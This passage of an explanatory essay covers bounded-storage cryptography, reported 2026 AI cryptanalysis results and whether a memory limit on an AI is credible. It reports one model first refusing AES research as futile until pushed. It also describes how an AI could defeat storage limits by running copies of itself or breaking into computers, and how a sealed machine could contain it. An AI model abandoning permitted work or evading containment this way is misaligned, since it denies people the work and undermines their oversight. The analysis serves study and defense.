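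The linear margin has to hold only during the broadcast. If someone had run the 1997 satellite for a day and Eve had stored 100 terabytes of it, the ten disks that could hold the whole broadcast today would not help her, because the part she didn't record is lost. With ordinary encryption, as Blanco-Romero and colleagues note, switching to a better cipher later cannot protect what an adversary has already recorded. The exponential margin applies only to trying every key, and a better algorithm can remove it at any time, including for old messages.

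For a secret that has to last fifty years, a twofold margin over Eve's storage at the time of transmission could therefore protect it better than a factor of $2^{128}$ against the best attack known today. But Alice has to be right about Eve's storage then, and she can't correct a mistake afterward.

### No large-scale use

Nobody appears to have deployed a bounded-storage cipher on a large scale. The University of California is offering a cipher developed at Santa Cruz for licensing, under the title *Techniques for Encryption based on Perfect Secrecy for Bounded Storage*, and an international patent application was published in 2023. The university suggests using the cipher for stored data as well as for communication. The model suits stored data poorly, because once the random string is gone, the owner can decrypt only with a saved pad as long as the data.

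Organizations that worry about harvested traffic are adopting post-quantum cryptography instead, which relies on problems that researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. That belief is unproved, as are the assumptions behind the systems being replaced, but post-quantum cryptography adds only about 2 kilobytes to each connection. Blanco-Romero and colleagues report that by late 2025 it protected more than half of the human-generated traffic through Cloudflare, a large network provider.

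## Memory or computation as the limit on a capable AI

The bounded storage model relies on a limit on what an adversary can store, whereas post-quantum cryptography and the systems it replaces rely on a limit on what she can compute. A highly capable AI might overcome either limit, by gathering more storage than anyone expected or by finding algorithms that people have missed.

### Three kinds of durability

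A security guarantee can be durable because it doesn't rest on a conjecture, because it doesn't weaken with time, or because it can't fail retroactively and expose messages sent years earlier.

Both kinds of limit require an estimate of the adversary's equipment. A limit on computation also requires a conjecture that nobody can solve some problem much faster than known methods do. The bounded storage model replaces this conjecture with a theorem. People or proof-checking software can check the theorem's proof line by line, which is impossible for a conjecture because it has no proof. Published proofs can still contain mistakes, as Dziembowski and Maurer's first proof of the quadratic bound did.

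Both limits weaken as equipment improves. Alice can offset faster computers by making her key a little longer, but she has to lengthen the stream in proportion to offset cheaper storage. A limit on computation is therefore easier to maintain, as long as the conjecture holds. However, a limit on memory protects old messages better, because Eve can't go back and record a stream that has ended. Raz's cipher is an exception, since its ciphertexts are short enough for Eve to store.

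| | Needs a hardness conjecture | If Eve's resources double | Old messages can become readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Yes | Slightly longer key | Yes |
| Symmetric cipher, such as AES | Yes | One more key bit | Yes |
| Short shared key and long random stream | No | Stream twice as long | No |
| Raz's cipher | No | Key and ciphertexts about 40 percent longer | Yes |

### HAWK and AES

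In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found an attack that weakens HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK uses. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, and the model found such a symmetry.

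For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If every step took equally long, the earlier attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same server.

The attack still takes exponential time and is impractical against HAWK's larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove most of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. No deployed system used HAWK, so none had to replace it.

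In Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it particularly concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. If so, years without a known attack are weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because they may mean only that too few experts had time to look for one.

The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that scrambles its input in seven rounds instead of ten. Full AES remains unbroken. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker first has to get $2^{105}$ chosen inputs encrypted under the victim's key. At 16 bytes each, that is as much data as all Internet users would transmit in about 70 billion years at the 2025 rate.

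At first the model refused to work on AES on the grounds that progress was impossible. It began producing new ideas after a researcher pointed out that models tended to give up on the problem and needed more prompting. Developing the attack then took about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. A record of failed AI attempts therefore also needs careful reading, since some models may have barely attempted the problem.

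### The RSA records

The security of RSA, an older public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In September 2026 the public factoring record was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, then Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors. Accounts disagree about AI's role in the first record. Ivezic credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin, while Scientific American reports that Lu apparently used no AI, though Devin gave conflicting answers.

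Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously for the ten days. Claude contributed engineering, and the mathematical method was already known.

An 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key, according to *New RSA number factored*. The usual formula for such comparisons gives about 75 bits for RSA-896, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. By that estimate, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take about a trillion GPU-years, which is impractical without a better algorithm or a large quantum computer.

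### Weaknesses in the mathematics

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum standards. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concludes that these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

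Ryan (2026) emphasizes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards remain unbroken. The new algorithm gains its advantage when the individual components of a lattice grow, but the standards fix the size of each component at 256 and add more components for extra security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break the smallest standard version. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The reviewers expect someone to improve the algorithm soon, but can't tell whether the improvements will matter in practice.

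A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found flaws in cryptographic systems that Internet users rely on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods or named the affected systems. Their remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography sooner, so the flaws are presumably in the public-key systems it replaces.

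A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *Every call* that it would take astonishing luck for all current protocols to survive AI mathematicians unscathed.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. This will protect new traffic but not traffic recorded before the move. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Eisele demonstrates the problem with a program that switches from RSA to a post-quantum standard. A file the program encrypted a week earlier still opens with the old RSA key, so anyone who copied the file and later breaks that key can read it.

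### P versus NP

AI has also settled several conjectures that complexity theorists use to reason about hard problems. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that finding a solution to a logical formula can take time exponential in the number of variables. The refutation has no direct practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store such a formula.

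In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for the harder problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P versus NP was still open in early December.

If someone proved that P = NP and found a fast enough algorithm, ordinary encryption with short keys would fail. The proofs for the traditional version of the bounded storage model would still hold, because they already assume Eve has unlimited computation.

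Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP, the security of ordinary cryptography, including AES and the post-quantum standards, would still be a conjecture. The proof would establish that some problems have hard cases. For a cipher, Alice must also be able to quickly generate random hard cases along with their solutions, and nobody knows how to derive this from P ≠ NP.

### Better algorithms can't compress randomness

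Being far better than people at cryptanalysis does not help an AI store a truly random stream. Even with the best possible compression program, an Eve with $m$ bits of memory can reconstruct a random $k$-bit stream with probability at most $2^{-(k-m)}$. If her memory is 100 bits too small for a petabit stream, her chance is about one in $10^{30}$. The extractor proofs give a similar guarantee for the pad if her memory is smaller than the stream by a wide enough margin.

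Later progress doesn't help her either, since an AI built in 2040 can use only what someone saved from a broadcast in 2026.

Bounded storage could also be useful if AI broke every public-key system but left symmetric ciphers intact. Green mentions this possibility, a hypothetical world cryptographers call Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. Strangers in that world could still use a long stream to agree on a key, because the protocol in *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* needs nothing stronger than a one-way function.

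Hybrid schemes, however, lose some of their appeal. They assume only that public-key encryption holds until the stream ends, which seemed modest when new attacks usually became public. Two companies have now found weaknesses and kept the details secret, so Alice can't be sure that Eve hasn't found them too. If Eve can already break the encryption, the limit on her memory no longer protects the message.

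### Pooled memory

A capable AI can get around a memory limit by acquiring more memory. It can buy disks or rent space in a cloud archive, and it may be able to run many copies of itself, each with its own storage.

Suppose Alice sends a two-terabyte stream, assuming that an AI agent can store only one terabyte. Two such agents can record all of it if one stores the first half and the other stores the second. They don't have to communicate during the broadcast, because they can agree on the division beforehand and combine their data afterward. The storage bound $m$ has to include the storage of everyone who hears the stream and might later share what they saved, because the model limits only the total number of stored bits.

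Eve's total storage may even include disks owned by people who mean no harm, because she can later buy or steal a recording of a public broadcast from an archive or a hobbyist. An AI that broke into a million computers and used 500 gigabytes on each would have half an exabyte without buying any disks, so an estimate based on prices and budgets could be much too low.

Adversaries can pool computing power too, but Alice can offset a million computers trying keys together with only 20 more key bits.

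### Replacing the memory limit with a deadline

Alice can't measure an adversary's storage from a distance. A machine with 20 terabytes can give exactly the same answers as a machine with 10, so no test of its answers can prove that it has only 10. (This argument is an inference, but a simple one.)

In *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries*, Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette propose a deadline instead of a storage limit, which Alice and Bob can't verify. Bob rejects late messages, so Eve has only a short time to tamper with a message before she must send something on. She can carry out at most $p$ elementary operations during that time, but her computing power is unlimited before and after it.

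Alice and Bob share no secret in this setting, so without the deadline Eve could decode the message as Bob does, write it down, encode it again and forward it without Bob noticing. To prevent this, encoding and decoding together must take more than $p$ operations. Alice and Bob have time for this because the deadline doesn't apply to their computations.

A deadline alone doesn't make a scheme for ordinary bits secure, however slow the decoding is. Eve can copy the ciphertext with one operation per bit, forward the original on time, and decode her copy over the following years. A memory limit stops this attack if the ciphertext is too long for her to store.

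Broadbent and colleagues therefore use qubits, which Eve can't copy in general. Sending each bit as a polarized photon isn't enough, though. The bases would have to be public, because Bob has no secret key, and Eve can copy a bit if she knows its basis. Their scheme scrambles all the qubits together:

1. A public random string specifies a long quantum computation.
2. Alice stores her message in some qubits and adds a larger number of qubits set to 0. She applies the computation to all of them and sends the result.
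3. Bob reverses the computation and measures the added qubits. If they are all 0, he reads the message. If not, he rejects the transmission.

Eve knows which computation Alice used but doesn't have time to reverse it. If she gets information about the message by doing something simpler, such as measuring some of the qubits or entangling them with her own, she almost certainly disturbs the added qubits, and Bob rejects. The proof covers every sequence of at most $p$ operations. When Bob accepts, what Eve has kept is almost exactly the same for every message, so unlimited computing power won't help her later. The construction works for any $p$ that is polynomial in the length of the message, and the work for Alice and Bob grows polynomially with $p$.

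The guarantee applies only when Bob accepts. Eve can keep the whole transmission, let the deadline pass and decode the message afterwards. Alice could reduce the damage by sending a random key this way and using it only after Bob confirms that he accepted it, but she would need a way to check that the confirmation is genuine.

Bob can enforce the deadline but not $p$, because the number of operations that fit into a millisecond depends on Eve's hardware, which he can't inspect any more than he can inspect her disks. An AI with an unexpectedly fast quantum computer might decode the message in time. A deadline does have one advantage over a storage limit, because extra machines let Eve do more operations at once but don't speed up steps that have to follow one another. But the scheme requires Alice and Bob to have quantum computers that can run long computations reliably, whereas the classical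 bounded-storage protocols need only ordinary equipment.

### Symmetric ciphers and full disks

If Alice and Bob already share a short key, they could use it with AES instead of a bounded-storage cipher. Recent results give them little reason to expect AES to fail. Green argues that designers of symmetric ciphers can make the ciphers' structure as messy as they like, whereas public-key systems need a problem with a shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of such problems, and the structure behind the shortcut may also help an attacker.

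Searching all 256-bit keys takes $2^{256}$ steps on an ordinary computer and about $2^{128}$ with the best general quantum search, more than any pool of machines could perform.

That margin depends on there being no better attack, and evidence from less-studied ciphers gives less assurance of that. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, required an infeasible $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ steps. Anthropic reports that Claude found an attack on the same number of rounds that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unbroken.

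If Alice and Bob can meet in person, they have a simpler option. They can fill two 20-terabyte disks with the same random bits for about $1,100 and use them as a one-time pad. That is enough for 20 million one-megabyte messages, and the security doesn't depend on a conjecture or on a limit to Eve's memory. If they destroy each part of the pad after use, someone who steals a disk later can't read the old messages. Cheap storage therefore makes the one-time pad easier to use and the bounded storage model harder to use. The model's advantage is that Alice and Bob need only a short key, or none.

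### Attacks that avoid the cipher

A capable adversary would probably look for an easier target than the cipher. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries before it attacked HAWK. These were programming errors, which can make even a perfect algorithm useless. A bounded-storage system would need very fast links and new software, and that software would have had far less testing than the libraries in use today.

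The source of the random stream is an especially attractive target. If Eve can secretly replace it with a pseudorandom generator, she only has to store the seed. Alice and Bob might never find out that the theorem doesn't apply to their stream, since the output of a good generator passes every practical test for randomness.

Eve could also break into Bob's computer and read his messages after he decrypts them, or persuade someone to hand them over. Neither a memory limit nor a computational one prevents this. A bounded-storage cipher helps only if she tries this after Bob has deleted the message and the pad.

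### When a limit on an AI's memory is credible

Nobody appears to have published a bounded-storage protocol designed for AI systems, so the rest of this section is inferred from the model's definitions and theorems.

A context window, the amount of text a language model can process at once, is too small to use as $m$. A window of a million tokens, each drawn from $2^{17}$ possible words or word fragments, holds 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A 4-megabyte stream would overflow it, but a model that can write to a file could save the whole stream on any computer. The model could also send the data to another machine or to another copy of itself.

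If an AI can use the Internet freely, Alice has to count all the storage it could buy, rent or break into. The earlier calculation for an Eve with a budget of a billion dollars a year is then a better starting point than the size of any one machine.

The limit is much more credible for an AI on a sealed machine that Alice, or an inspector she trusts, has examined. If the machine can store $S$ bits and its outgoing connection carries at most $r$ bits per second, then during a broadcast of $T$ seconds

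$$m \le S + rT.$$

Suppose the machine has 10 terabytes, including its working memory, and an outgoing connection of 1 megabit per second. At 100 gigabits per second, a stream of 20 terabytes takes about 27 minutes. In that time the AI can send out only 200 megabytes, so it can save barely more than half of the stream. Such a stream is far more practical than the one Alice would need against the billion-dollar Eve, which would take 15 days at a petabit per second.

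For example, the AI could be the receiver in an oblivious transfer and obtain one of two confidential records without revealing which one it chose. Only the receiver's memory has to be limited. The AI and the owner of the records would each store about 100 megabytes from a stream of this length, according to the formula for Ding's protocol with 1,000 positions per set.

The inspection has to cover every component that can hold data, including spare chips and any device within wireless range. The broadcast must also reach only the sealed machine, since an accomplice outside could record whatever the AI can't. In the traditional version of the model, the seal matters only until the stream ends. After that, the machine couldn't recover the second record even if someone connected it to the largest data center in the world.
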